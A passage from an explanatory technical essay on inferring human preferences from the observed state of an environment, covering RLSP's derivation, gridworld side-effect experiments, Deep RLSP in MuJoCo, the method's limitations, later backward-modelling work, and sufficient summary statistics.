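The first two terms give the expected total after Alice chooses $a_t$, and the third gives the expected total before she chooses. If her choice reduces the expected number of broken vases, the gradient lowers the weight on broken vases. Because the calculation takes an expectation over next states, her choice gets no credit for luck, such as when she walks close to a shelf and a glass happens to survive. The usual approximation relies on luck averaging out over many recorded paths, so it doesn't work for a robot that has only one state.

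In the worked calculation with a single crossing, the vase is intact, so Alice took the detour. At $w=0$ the robot expects 0.731 broken vases and the history contains none, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is 0.731. At $w=3$ the gradient is still 0.119, and it never reaches zero, because a stronger dislike of breakage always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. Maximum likelihood alone would therefore increase $w$ without limit.

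A prior has to limit $w$, and Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero. In the example, a standard deviation of 1 gives $w\approx0.60$, and a standard deviation of 3 gives $w\approx2.16$. If a detour lowers the robot's reward by 1, the robot would drive through the vase with the first prior and go round it with the second. The size of $w$ therefore depends largely on the designer's choice of prior, although the intact vase determines its sign.

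To avoid listing histories, the algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by storing the answers to shorter ones. Many histories pass through the same state at the same time, and from there on they share the same future. The robot therefore needs only two stored quantities for each state and time. One is $p_t(s)$, the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. The other is $G_t(s)$, which adds up, over all partial histories that reach $s$ at time $t$, the probability of each one times its gradient so far. Let $g_t(s,a)$ stand for the bracket in the previous formula, and let $k_t(s,a,s')=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)$ be the probability that Alice, in state $s$, takes action $a$ and ends up in $s'$. The updates are

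$$p_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}k_t(s,a,s')\,p_t(s)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}k_t(s,a,s')\,\big(G_t(s)+p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)\big)$$

with $G_{-T}=0$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$. The robot adds the gradient of the log prior, moves $\theta$ a small step in that direction, and starts again with a new policy.

In a world with 1,000 states and five deterministic actions, each time step takes about 5,000 updates, so 100 steps take about 500,000. There are about $10^{70}$ action sequences of that length.

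### Five small worlds

The inferred reward is a poor test subject by itself. It usually ranks the observed state at or near the top, so a robot that followed it would often just stand still. Shah and colleagues instead gave the robot a specified reward, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, that left out something Alice cared about, and asked whether the inferred reward would make up for the omission. The robot planned with the sum

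$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

and they scored its behaviour by the true reward.

They compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed the specified reward alone. Another paid a penalty for any deviation from the features of the observed state. The third used *relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which penalises a robot for closing off possibilities. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be the probability of ever reaching state $y$ from state $x$ under the best policy for getting there, and let $s'_t$ be the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is

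$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\rho(s'_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a large penalty.

The five worlds were as follows:

- **Vase room.** The specified reward is for reaching the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the true reward also penalises breaking it.
- **Toy train.** A train runs round a track in the same room and breaks if the robot steps on it.
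- **Apples.** There are three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to discover the task.
- **Batteries.** The train stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries at the start, and one is left. In the easy version the specified reward covers both the door and a running train. In the hard version it covers only the door.
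- **Far-away vase.** The vase is on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's.

The table shows which robots behaved as the true reward requires, in the experiments where RLSP knew Alice's starting state.

| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase room | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples | No | No | No | Yes |
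| Batteries, easy | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The deviation penalty failed with the toy train. The train's position is one of the features, so the robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. In their example, a penalty for departing from the starting state leads a robot to take a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. RLSP put no weight on the train's position because its dynamics model already accounted for that position, so it was not evidence about Alice.

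Both penalties failed in the hard battery world because they count using up a battery as damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to what people want from their environment. The penalty works to the extent that people have already arranged their environment as they like it, but maintaining some arrangements requires further changes.

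Lindner and colleagues reran the five worlds with an approximate version of RLSP, which behaved like the exact one, and with a shortcut that skips the past and rewards resemblance to the observed state. Comparing the two helps show whether the simulated histories contributed anything beyond the observed state. With the batteries, the shortcut implied that nobody should use them up, since the observed state still had one. With the apples, it rewarded the robot for staying where it started as well as for filling the basket, so the robot neglected the farthest tree. The shortcut also failed in the vase room, but only because the feature counted broken vases and got a weight of zero, since there were none. Counting unbroken vases would probably have fixed this.

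### Weights that one state cannot separate

RLSP often produced the right behaviour from questionable reward weights. In the battery world, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. Shah and colleagues note that these two preferences are nearly indistinguishable in this environment. Alice used up a battery and powered the train in a single act, so either preference explains it.

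The confusion did no harm because the robot had the same options as Alice. If the room also had a rubbish bin, a dislike of batteries would give the robot a reason to throw the last one away, and the train would stop for good ten steps later. This is a small example of the transfer problem from the theorems.

The apples show the same pattern. Alice had carried every apple in the basket from a tree. The robot inferred a positive weight for apples in the basket, a negative weight for apples on trees, and a small positive weight for carrying an apple. It harvested apples as it should, but because apples on trees have negative weight, a robot that could shake the trees would earn reward for dropping apples on the ground.

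In the vase room, the inferred reward included a small positive weight on carpets, although carpets don't affect the true reward. The paths from Alice's known starting point to her door usually cross carpets. Wanting to reach the door and liking carpets both make such paths more probable, so the gradient raises both weights somewhat. Shah and colleagues call this overfitting to the few histories consistent with the evidence.

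The method gave the far-away vase a weight near zero. Alice would have had to make a long trip to break it, and Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that such trips contribute little to the likelihood. The vase would probably have survived whatever she thought of it. Shah and colleagues call this result a limitation of the method, because the robot then breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues call the near-zero weight the right answer, because the state holds no significant evidence about the vase. Both descriptions are accurate, since the inference is correct but the robot acts on it badly by treating an unknown weight as zero.

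That zero comes from the prior. If the prior had been a Gaussian centred on 5, the same room would have left the weight near 5 and the robot would have gone round the vase. A weight near zero could also mean either that the evidence suggests indifference or that there is no evidence.

### When the robot does not know where Alice began

A real robot will rarely know what state a room was in before people used it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiments with a uniform prior, which makes every possible starting state equally likely.

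The spurious weight on carpets almost disappeared. Alice might have started anywhere, and many of the possible routes to her door avoid the carpets, so liking carpets no longer helps explain why she is there. The penalty on broken vases also shrank, because many of the new histories never bring her near the vase. The penalty on a broken train grew slightly, perhaps because some of these histories start her closer to the track.

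The weight on apples in the basket also fell, because the basket might have held one or two apples from the start, in which case Alice picked fewer. Histories that start with three or more apples in the basket are impossible, because they cannot lead to a basket with two. The robot still harvested apples.

In the battery world, the inferred weight on a stopped train was oddly close to zero, and even slightly positive. The setup required the battery to have gone into the train exactly two steps before the robot arrived. If the train began with very little charge, Alice must have let it stop even though she could have acted sooner. Including these histories raised the inferred weight. The robot still delivered the battery, probably because it had inferred a dislike of batteries, though putting the battery in the rubbish bin would have satisfied that motive just as well.

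With the uniform prior, the robot also avoided the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to the black door would have gone through the vase. In that case, the intact vase is evidence that she avoided it. Shah and colleagues remark that, counterintuitively, uncertainty improved the result by making the histories more diverse.

The robot with the uniform prior was right because the true reward happened to penalise broken vases. Alice actually started in the bottom left corner, and from there she would have left the same room behind even if she cared nothing for vases, so the robot would have concluded that she cared in either case. This inference is justified when the robot does not know the starting state, as in the worked calculation, where a vase that might have been on Alice's route raised the probability that she cares from 0.50 to 0.60. But a robot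 that knows the starting state would not reliably gain anything by using a uniform prior instead.

Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that the prior over starting states does not need to be chosen with particular care. This holds for behaviour in four of the five worlds, where the robot succeeded with both priors, but changing the prior affected the weights more than the behaviour.

### The wrong number of steps

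Shah and colleagues also varied the robot's assumed $T$ while keeping the true number of steps fixed. They used the uniform prior over starting states, because knowing the starting state often rules out the assumed $T$. For example, if Alice is eight squares from where she began, she can't have got there in five steps.

When the assumed $T$ was too small, performance got worse. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted.

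When the assumed $T$ was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, because an intact vase is stronger evidence that someone took care if more time has passed. But it got worse at learning which tasks to do. Suppose each trip to a tree takes five steps. If Alice has two apples after ten steps, she used every opportunity to pick them. If the robot assumes that 100 steps have passed, it infers that she passed up 18 of 20 opportunities and so does not want apples much.

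The results also got worse in the batteries environment. If Alice had been in the room for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and no reward function explains that delay well.

The good performance at avoiding damage may be misleading. In the worked calculation, assuming too many crossings made the robot far too sure that Alice cared. The same error would look like a success in these experiments, because the true reward penalises breaking every vase and every breakable train in them. None of the five worlds contains an intact object that Alice would happily have broken, so they cannot show whether a robot that overestimates $T$ would protect such an object at the expense of its task.

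### What a single best guess leaves out

RLSP gives one set of weights. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples from the whole posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher:

1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the prior, work out Alice's policy, and calculate $p(s_0\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$.
2. Propose nearby weights $\theta'$ by adding random noise to $\theta$, and calculate the same product for them.
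3. Move to $\theta'$ if its product is larger. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay at $\theta$.
4. Record the current weights and repeat from step 2.

Each proposal needs another run of soft value iteration. In initial experiments, this version was slower and noisier than the gradient method, and they did not pursue it. They also averaged the samples before using them, so the robot again acted on a single set of weights.

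A robot that only maximises expected reward would make the same choices with the posterior mean of the reward weights as with the full posterior. This is because the reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward of any plan, averaged over the posterior, equals its reward under the mean weights.

The mean hides how uncertain the robot is. Suppose one robot is certain that $w=3$ and another gives equal probability to $w=0$ and $w=6$. Both have a mean of 3, so both will make a detour that lowers the reward by 2. The second robot could do better by asking Alice first, since there is an even chance that she would tell it to take the short path. The mean also hides dependencies between weights. In the battery world, a posterior would show that if Alice does not dislike batteries then she must want the train to run, and vice versa, but the mean gives a moderate value to both.

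Shah and colleagues list the uses of the full posterior that they gave up. A robot could use it to avoid plans that go badly under some plausible weights, which would have protected the far-away vase. It could also find the features it is unsure about, or those where it is sure that Alice disagrees with her own instructions, and ask her about them.

Such disagreements are common, because an inferred reward favours leaving things as they are and Alice's instructions usually call for a change. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if her room is messy, the inferred reward will not encourage the robot to clean it, even if she has just asked it to. They suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the conditions she kept to, so that the robot could adopt only the conditions. One state from one person offers little basis for this split, though several people with different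 tasks and the same conditions would offer more.

### Preferences that nobody had to work for

The method cannot detect preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in Shah and colleagues' example. A simulated past ends with a breathable atmosphere whether or not the simulated people want one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. If the prior is centred on zero, the robot is then indifferent to oxygen, as it is to the far-away vase.

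A robot that assigned some reward to everything that accompanies a goal might infer that people like carbon dioxide, which would be worse than being indifferent to it. People release carbon dioxide when they heat their homes and drive to work, just as Alice crosses carpets on her way to the door.

Agents penalized for change do better here because they preserve whatever is present, however it got there. They would preserve the oxygen for the same reason they preserved the far-away vase, but they would also leave the train without power. Shah and colleagues consider the gap of limited relevance for household robots, but think it may become important for more capable systems, which could affect things that no human has ever had to look after.

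### How gracefully do errors degrade?

Shah and colleagues conclude from the experiments with $T$ that the method's performance "degrades gracefully". They say that a robot with the wrong $T$ does at worst about as well as one that follows only the specified reward.

The mechanism is plausible for errors that weaken the evidence. If a wrong $T$ makes the observed state about equally improbable under every reward, the prior pulls the weights to zero and the robot follows the specified reward. This is only modestly reassuring, because the specified reward leads the robot to break the vase.

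Other errors make the robot see evidence of preferences where there is none. A robot that mistakes a steel vase for porcelain becomes surer that Alice is careful. A robot whose dynamics leave out the settling of dust would have to assume that Alice put the dust on a dusty vase, and would infer that she wants it there. Shah and colleagues varied the starting state and $T$ but kept everything else in the simulator correct, so they did not test wrong dynamics, missing features or a person with habits.

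The design of the tests also favours success. Each world supplies a single observed state, so the results show that the method can work but not how often. The results also depend on the trade-off $\lambda$, which Shah and colleagues tuned for every method, including the baselines. Lindner and colleagues found no clear way to set it. In their rerun, they raised the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which made sense because they knew that the specified reward encouraged bad behaviour. A robot in a real house would not have this information. Shah and colleagues also compared adding the two rewards with centring the prior for Alice's weights on the specified reward, and found little difference, with a slight advantage for adding them.

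"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" warns that the robustness to $T$ and to the starting state may be specific to gridworlds. People make long plans with many parts, and a robot that assumes too short a past may mistake the middle of a plan for the goal.

Later work on household robots supports some of this caution, although it infers preferences from how objects are arranged, without simulating how they got there. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) reports that methods relying only on the current scene do poorly when a home contains few objects, so its benchmark also lets the robot use earlier observations of the person arranging things. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that preferences become harder to understand as homes get more complex, with more furniture and clutter,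 and that a robot may sometimes need to abstain from placing an object. RLSP as tested always returns a definite set of weights, so it cannot abstain.

The exact calculation doesn't scale to rooms with many more objects, because each additional object that can be whole or broken doubles the number of states. Twenty more vases would multiply the work by about a million. An environment as complex as a real house requires a method that samples histories instead of summing over all of them.

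## Continuous-control experiments with learned models of the past

Lindner and colleagues built *Deep RLSP*, a version of RLSP that samples histories, and tested it in 2021 on bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The cheetah is a flat runner with two legs, the hopper has one leg, and the pendulum is a pole hinged to a cart. Each body's state is a list of continuous numbers, so no table could hold all the states, and the recursion used in the gridworlds is impossible. The body's own earlier behaviour takes the place of Alice's. For example, the task might be to infer what the cheetah was trying to do from a state in which it is balancing on its front leg.

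### Rolling backwards from the observed state

Deep RLSP replaces the sum over all histories with a few plausible ones, which it generates by running time backwards from the observed state. It needs several learned parts:

1. Let the body act at random and record what happens. This requires no human data.
2. Train an *encoder* $\phi$ on the recordings. It turns each state into a short list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^{\top}\phi(s)$.
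3. Train an *inverse dynamics model* on the recordings. Given a state and the action that led to it, the model predicts the state before.
4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to earn the reward under the current weights $\theta$.
5. Let this policy act, and train an *inverse policy* on the results. Given a state, it predicts the action that the policy took just before.
6. Start from the observed state and alternate between the two inverse models for $T$ steps, predicting the last action, then the state before it, and so on.
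7. Run the policy forward for $T$ steps from the state where the backward path ended.
8. Change $\theta$ in the direction of the difference between the two paths' features, and return to step 4.

The last step is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Big]\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the observed cheetah is balancing and the first policy simply falls over. The backward path contains raised hind legs and the forward path contains a body on the ground, so the update rewards raised legs and penalises lying down. The next policy falls less often. Once the forward paths have the same features as the backward ones, the difference is zero and learning stops.

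Both paths start from the same earlier state, so the difference between them reflects what the body did and not where it began.

### What the approximation leaves out

The exact gradient for one history can be rearranged to show what this update omits. With $F_t(s)$ again standing for the features that the policy can expect to accumulate from state $s$ at time $t$, the gradient is

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)\;-\;F_{-T}(s_{-T})\;+\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]-F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

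The first term is the feature count of the backward path, and the second is the expected feature count of the forward path. Deep RLSP drops the third term, which corrects for luck by comparing an action's expected outcome with its actual outcome.

The correction averages to zero over histories simulated forwards, but not over histories selected for ending in the observed state, because that selection overrepresents lucky outcomes. Suppose Alice either walks close to a shelf, which breaks a glass half the time, or takes a detour, which never breaks it. The robot finds the glass intact and starts from a weight of zero on broken glass, under which she takes each route equally often. The exact gradient is $-0.083$. Without the correction it is $-0.25$, three times as large, because the glass surviving by chance is treated as evidence of Alice's preferences.

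MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the omission caused no error in these experiments. In a house, where accidents happen by chance, it would make people seem more careful than they are.

The inverse models introduce another approximation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the person was in state $s$ and took action $a$ just before a known state is proportional to the product of three factors. These are the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to the known state, the probability that the policy picks $a$ in $s$, and the probability $p_t(s)$ that the person was in $s$ at that time. The last factor depends on where they started. Deep RLSP trains its inverse models without the starting-state distribution, so the models instead reflect how often each state appeared in their training data. A robot that knows Alice began in the bottom left corner cannot use that fact, and its simulation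 backward in time may end somewhere she could never have started. The starting state matters because, in the gridworlds, it determined whether an intact vase was evidence about her preferences.

### The encoder as a summary statistic

The encoder in the experiments was part of a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses each state into a few numbers and the other is trained to rebuild the state from them. In simulation-based inference terms, those numbers are a learned summary statistic. The robot begins its backward simulation from the full state, but it compares past and present behaviour only through the summary.

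An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct states, and these may not capture what people care about. In an image of a room, the position of a large rug accounts for far more of the image than a hairline crack in a vase, so a compact encoding might keep the rug and lose the crack. The reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so it could not then penalise cracks. The encoder therefore limits both the evidence available for inferring preferences and the preferences that the reward can represent, as the designer's list of features did in the gridworlds. Because the features are learned rather than chosen by hand, it is harder to tell what they leave out.

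The training data also matter. Random actions rarely produce a cheetah that runs or stands on one leg, so the encoder and inverse dynamics model may have been trained on few states like the one they are applied to.

Lindner and colleagues decided against training the encoder with the same gradient as the reward weights, which would have made it learn whatever features best explain the observed state. They did so because a single state would support a reward for being in exactly that state. A flexible enough encoder could learn a feature that equals 1 in the observed state and 0 everywhere else. With a large weight on this feature, the simulated person would do everything possible to reach that state, and no other reward would make it more probable. If Alice's mug stands three centimetres from the edge of the table, the best explanation would be that she wants it exactly there.

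Fixing the encoder in advance prevents this because the features have to describe many states. There is still a broader preference for leaving things as they are, as in the gridworlds. Shah calls this preference a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

### Running and balancing a pole

In the main tests, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on a known reward, such as one for running forward, and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's behaviour. They gave Deep RLSP only these states, then used the original reward to score the policy it learned. They repeated each test with three random seeds.

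The experiments also included an ablation that ignores the past. It uses the features of the observed state, or their average if there are several observed states, directly as reward weights, so it rewards the body for resembling what the observer saw. This is the continuous version of the shortcut that failed with the apples and batteries.

| Task, with one observed state | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Ablation without the past |
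|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Balancing the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |

On the cheetah, the ablation, which did not simulate the past, reached 93 per cent of the reference score, while the full method reached only 43 per cent. On the pendulum, the ablation failed completely, but the full method sometimes succeeded.

Scores varied widely between seeds. On the pendulum, the standard error of Deep RLSP's score was almost as large as the score, as would happen if one run balanced nearly to the end and two failed immediately. On the backward-running cheetah, the standard error was a little under half the score. With 10 or 50 states, the cheetah's scores were higher and varied much less, but remained far below the reference. More states did not make the pendulum results reliable. The hopper also learned to move forward, though less well than a policy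 trained on the true reward.

A plausible explanation for the contrast between the two tasks is that the state of a MuJoCo body includes velocities as well as positions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task easier than it sounds. A single state of a running cheetah includes its fast backward velocity. Rewarding that velocity is nearly the same as rewarding running, so there is no need to work out how the cheetah came to be moving.

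The pendulum task is different because each trial begins with the pole almost upright, so a state from the middle of a successful trial closely resembles one in which the policy has not yet acted. The later state is informative only because an unattended pole would have fallen by then. This is the same argument as for the vase, and it requires considering the past. The pendulum was therefore the closest of these tasks to the original problem, and Deep RLSP succeeded on it only some of the time.

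### Balancing and jumping cheetahs

Learning from a state would be most useful for behaviours that are hard to write down as a reward. Lindner and colleagues produced several such behaviours with DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills without being given a task. They sampled states from two of the skills and gave them to Deep RLSP.

From a single state, Deep RLSP learned roughly how to make the cheetah balance on its front leg, although the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground and it was not very good at keeping its balance. Deep RLSP needed about 50 states to reproduce the other skill, a jump.

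The difference is understandable because a single state shows more of some skills than others. A balancing cheetah holds roughly the same posture throughout, so any state represents the whole skill. A jumping cheetah crouches, rises, falls and lands, so a state from the middle of the fall could also come from a stumble or a dive, and a reward for that state alone does not specify that the cheetah should crouch first. Fifty states cover the different phases. For a household robot, they would correspond to fifty visits at different times, since a single visit shows Alice's routines at only one point.

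These skills had no true reward, so Lindner and colleagues judged the results by watching videos. This can show whether a cheetah is balancing or has fallen, but it doesn't measure how much of the skill the method recovered.

### Ten steps into the past

The simulated past in these experiments was at most 10 steps long. For the cheetah, ten steps last about half a second.

Errors in the inverse models make it difficult to simulate longer pasts. Each backward step starts from a state that the model predicted, so a mistake in one step carries into the next. If every step enlarges an existing error by half, ten steps multiply it by almost 58 and twenty by more than 3,000. Predictions of the future have the same problem, but going backwards adds another, because different pasts can lead to the same present. A ball lying still in the middle of the floor could have rolled there from the left or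 the right. A model trained to minimise its average squared error would predict a position in between, as if the ball had been lying still all along.

Half a second of past behavior is enough for running or balancing, because the body repeats the same short cycle. Evidence of preferences about a house builds up over a longer time. A robot that looks back only a few steps would miss most of the evidence about vases, which comes from the many occasions when the resident could have broken one but didn't. It would also face the problems that too short a past caused in the gridworlds.

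Lindner and colleagues did not expect their simple networks to work in much larger environments or on real robots. They hoped that progress in learned models of environments would carry over to the inverse models.

### Imitation without a recovered reward

These experiments measured whether a policy behaved like the one that had produced the states. They did not compare the inferred reward with the true one or give it to a different agent. Lindner and colleagues could use the inferred policy directly because the "human" and the "robot" had the same body and acted in the same environment. They noted that a realistic application would not allow this.

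The ablation shows that imitating a behavior can be very different from recovering the reward behind it. The cheetah's true reward is mainly for speed. The ablation's reward is for resembling one moment of a run, including what the legs were doing, yet it produced nearly as high a score. The two rewards would probably favor different behavior in a body with shorter legs, which would have a different best way to run. Skalse and Abate proved that this transfer problem can arise even when the observer knows the whole policy.

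The inferred reward could have been tested directly in the running tasks, because the true reward was known. One test would have been to measure the distance between the two rewards. Another would have been to change the cheetah's weight and legs, train a new policy on the inferred reward, and score that policy by the true reward. A high score would have been evidence that the method had learned what the original policy was trained to achieve.

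The simulated human also suited the method unusually well. Lindner and colleagues learned the policies inside Deep RLSP with *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours some randomness. Its noisy choices resemble those of the maximum-causal-entropy model from which RLSP starts. The states came from policies trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single reward, so they reflected no habits, false beliefs or procrastination. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the method works when its model of the person is wrong.

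### Bob's messy room

Bob may prefer a tidy room but leave his messy because he doesn't think tidying is worth the effort or because he keeps putting it off. A robot that treats the room as evidence of what he wants may wrongly infer that he wants the mess.

The exact method is partly protected against inferring that Bob likes a mess, because a mess, like the dust on a vase, appears without effort and is therefore weak evidence that he likes it. It is better evidence that he doesn't think tidiness is worth the effort. If he procrastinates, even that conclusion may be wrong, because he may value a tidy room highly and still never start tidying.

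The inference changes when the simulated past is very short. A room does not become messy in ten small steps, so the backward path starts and ends with a mess. If the current policy would leave things where they are, the forward and backward paths match and the robot learns nothing about tidiness. If the policy would start to tidy, the update lowers the weight on tidiness because Bob did not tidy during those ten steps, even though he may only have been asleep.

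Deep RLSP keeps RLSP's assumption that a single person produced the observed state, but most homes, offices and streets are shaped by several people. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a kitchen and use the same number of cups. Alice's reward for washing a cup is 2 higher than for leaving it dirty, so under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ she washes 88 per cent of hers. Bob's reward for washing a cup is 2 lower than for leaving it, so he washes 12 per cent of his. Half of all the cups are therefore clean. A robot that assumes a single person would infer that this person is indifferent to washing up, which is true of neither Alice nor Bob. Because this inference fits the overall share of clean cups perfectly, more days of observation in the same kitchen would make the robot more certain of it.

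If the cups have names on them, the robot can tell the two people apart, but it then needs a model with two reward functions. It also has to decide whose preferences to follow, which it cannot infer from the state. Lindner and colleagues left the case of several people open.

### Goals inferred from a snapshot

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a cognitive science paper, is the closest successor. Its method infers an agent's goal from one snapshot by tracing paths backwards, using techniques from computer graphics for tracing light from a camera back to its source. This corrects two of the weaknesses described above.

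The first correction accounts for where the agent started. The algorithm picks a predecessor of the observed state, favouring states from which the agent was likely to move there, and continues backwards, stopping at each step with some probability. When it stops, it multiplies the path's weight by the prior probability that the agent started in the state it has reached, and adjusts for how it chose the path. Averaged over many samples, the result is the correct likelihood.

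Shah and colleagues wrote that RLSP's performance degrades gracefully when $T$, the assumed length of the past, is wrong, whereas Chandra and colleagues call RLSP highly sensitive to $T$. Chandra and colleagues instead average over pasts of every length and assume that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any point on the agent's path. Their method therefore allows for an agent who is halfway through a task, such as laying the table.

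The method is also fast. In a grid of 49 squares, an earlier approach that simulated paths forwards and rejected those that missed the observed state used more than 300,000 samples for each possible goal. Tracing paths backwards gave comparable results with 10 samples. But the algorithm only works when the probability of each move is known. It also checks every candidate goal in turn, which is practical for three gems in a grid but not for a continuous range of reward weights.

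A demonstration by Chandra and colleagues shows how much including velocities in the snapshot helped Deep RLSP. Their snapshot of a pole balanced on a cart shows only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The algorithm knows the controller's policy and has to infer the velocities. When the pole has nearly fallen, it infers that the pole is falling fast and that the cart is moving quickly to catch it. When the pole is nearly upright, it cannot tell whether the cart is moving left or right. So some snapshots don't determine the motion even when the policy is known, and an observer who also had to learn the policy's goal would know less. Chandra and colleagues also had to train a network to approximate the physics in reverse, because computing the reverse physics directly is often ill-posed.

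In another demonstration, a thief heads for the exit of a museum while a guard chases. The algorithm infers from their positions which agent is the thief and which door is the exit, though the result is ambiguous when the positions are symmetrical. This extends the inference beyond a single person, but the algorithm is given the fact that one agent is fleeing and the other is chasing, and nobody can supply such a description of Alice and Bob's kitchen.

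Chandra and colleagues compared their main results with the judgements of 200 people in each experiment, and the two agreed well. This supports the algorithm as a model of how people interpret a scene, but it doesn't show that the inferred goals are right, since people and the algorithm could make the same mistake.

### Better models of the past since 2021

Other researchers have built models that run backwards, mostly for purposes other than learning what someone wants. *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) starts from a goal the designer has chosen and generates paths leading to it, which a policy then learns to imitate. According to *Looking Backward* (2024), that method depends heavily on the quality of its backward model and was tested only on fairly simple mazes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse model to DreamerV3,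 a system that learns by simulating the results of its actions, to explain an agent's behaviour by showing what would have had to be different. *Rollback* (2026) rewinds a learned video model of a robot's surroundings by restoring stored moments, which a robot entering Alice's room would not have.

The work closest to a real room is *Time-Reversed Imaging* (Bacca, Conteras and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 100 scenes in which someone sat down, touched something, moved an object or spilled a liquid, and asked AI models to reconstruct what had happened from the traces left behind. They argue that an ordinary photograph is compatible with an unlimited number of pasts, so they added thermal and ultraviolet images, which show body heat on a chair or skin oil on a table. Thirty seconds after the event, the best model named the right action in 88 per cent of scenes.

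They also measured how closely the main objects in the reconstructed image overlapped with their true positions, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.41 with an ordinary image alone. Thermal and ultraviolet images raised it to 0.57, and having a model first describe the event in words raised it to 0.74. With all of these aids, the overlap was 0.89 five seconds after the event and 0.51 after three minutes, when most of the heat had gone. Longer delays bring back the problem that limited Deep RLSP to ten steps, but here the cause is fading evidence.

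Such a model could give a household robot better histories than Deep RLSP's small networks can, but the robot would still have to infer why someone sat in the chair. The model also reconstructs only one plausible past, while inferring rewards requires the probabilities of the alternatives. If Alice may have taken either of two routes past the vase, a single convincing picture of her on the safer one would make the robot too confident that she was being careful.

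Research on tidying robots instead predicts where people will put things. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, the best method matched the user's own choice for 59 per cent of objects when it could learn from that user's earlier arrangements. The score measures only whether placements match, so a robot could do well by copying the user's habits without learning which of them the user cares about.

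As of December 2026, no known successor to Deep RLSP has directly tested whether simulating the past recovers a reward function in a continuous environment. Researchers now have far better tools for generating plausible histories, but the evidence on reward inference in these environments still comes mainly from the 2021 experiments, which measured how well the method imitated behavior.

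## Tests of simulation-based inference: poor summaries, overconfidence and wrong simulators

Statisticians can test an inference method by choosing parameters, generating data from them, and checking whether the method recovers those parameters. The Deep RLSP experiments did not include this kind of test. Such tests have exposed summaries that lose evidence, posteriors that are too narrow, and simulators that do not match reality. All three problems can also affect a robot that infers rewards.

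### Summaries that lose the evidence

In terms of the posterior, a summary $S(y)$ of the data $y$ is sufficient if, for every prior,

$$p(\theta\mid S(y))=p(\theta\mid y)$$

For 100 measurements from a normal distribution with known variance, the sample average is a sufficient statistic for the mean. The median is not sufficient, and using it instead gives a posterior about 25 per cent wider, as if the analyst had thrown away 36 of the measurements.

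The median has an advantage over the average if some of the data are faulty. If someone records one of 100 measurements as 1,000 when it should be 0, the average moves by 10 and the median hardly moves. Kelly and colleagues point out that losing information can make an inference more reliable if that information concerns features irrelevant to the question.

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the simulator, as an extension of the vase example shows. Suppose the robot visits 20 rooms, each of which Alice crossed once. In ten of them the detour costs her 1 in effort, and in the other ten it costs 3. If she has no habits and her rationality factor is 1, the likelihood is

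$$p(y\mid w)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\,y_i(w-c_i)}}{1+e^{\,w-c_i}}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if vase $i$ is intact and 0 if it is broken, and $c_i$ is the effort of the detour. The only term that combines $w$ with the data is $w\sum_i y_i$. The number of intact vases is therefore sufficient for $w$, and the robot can forget which vases they were.

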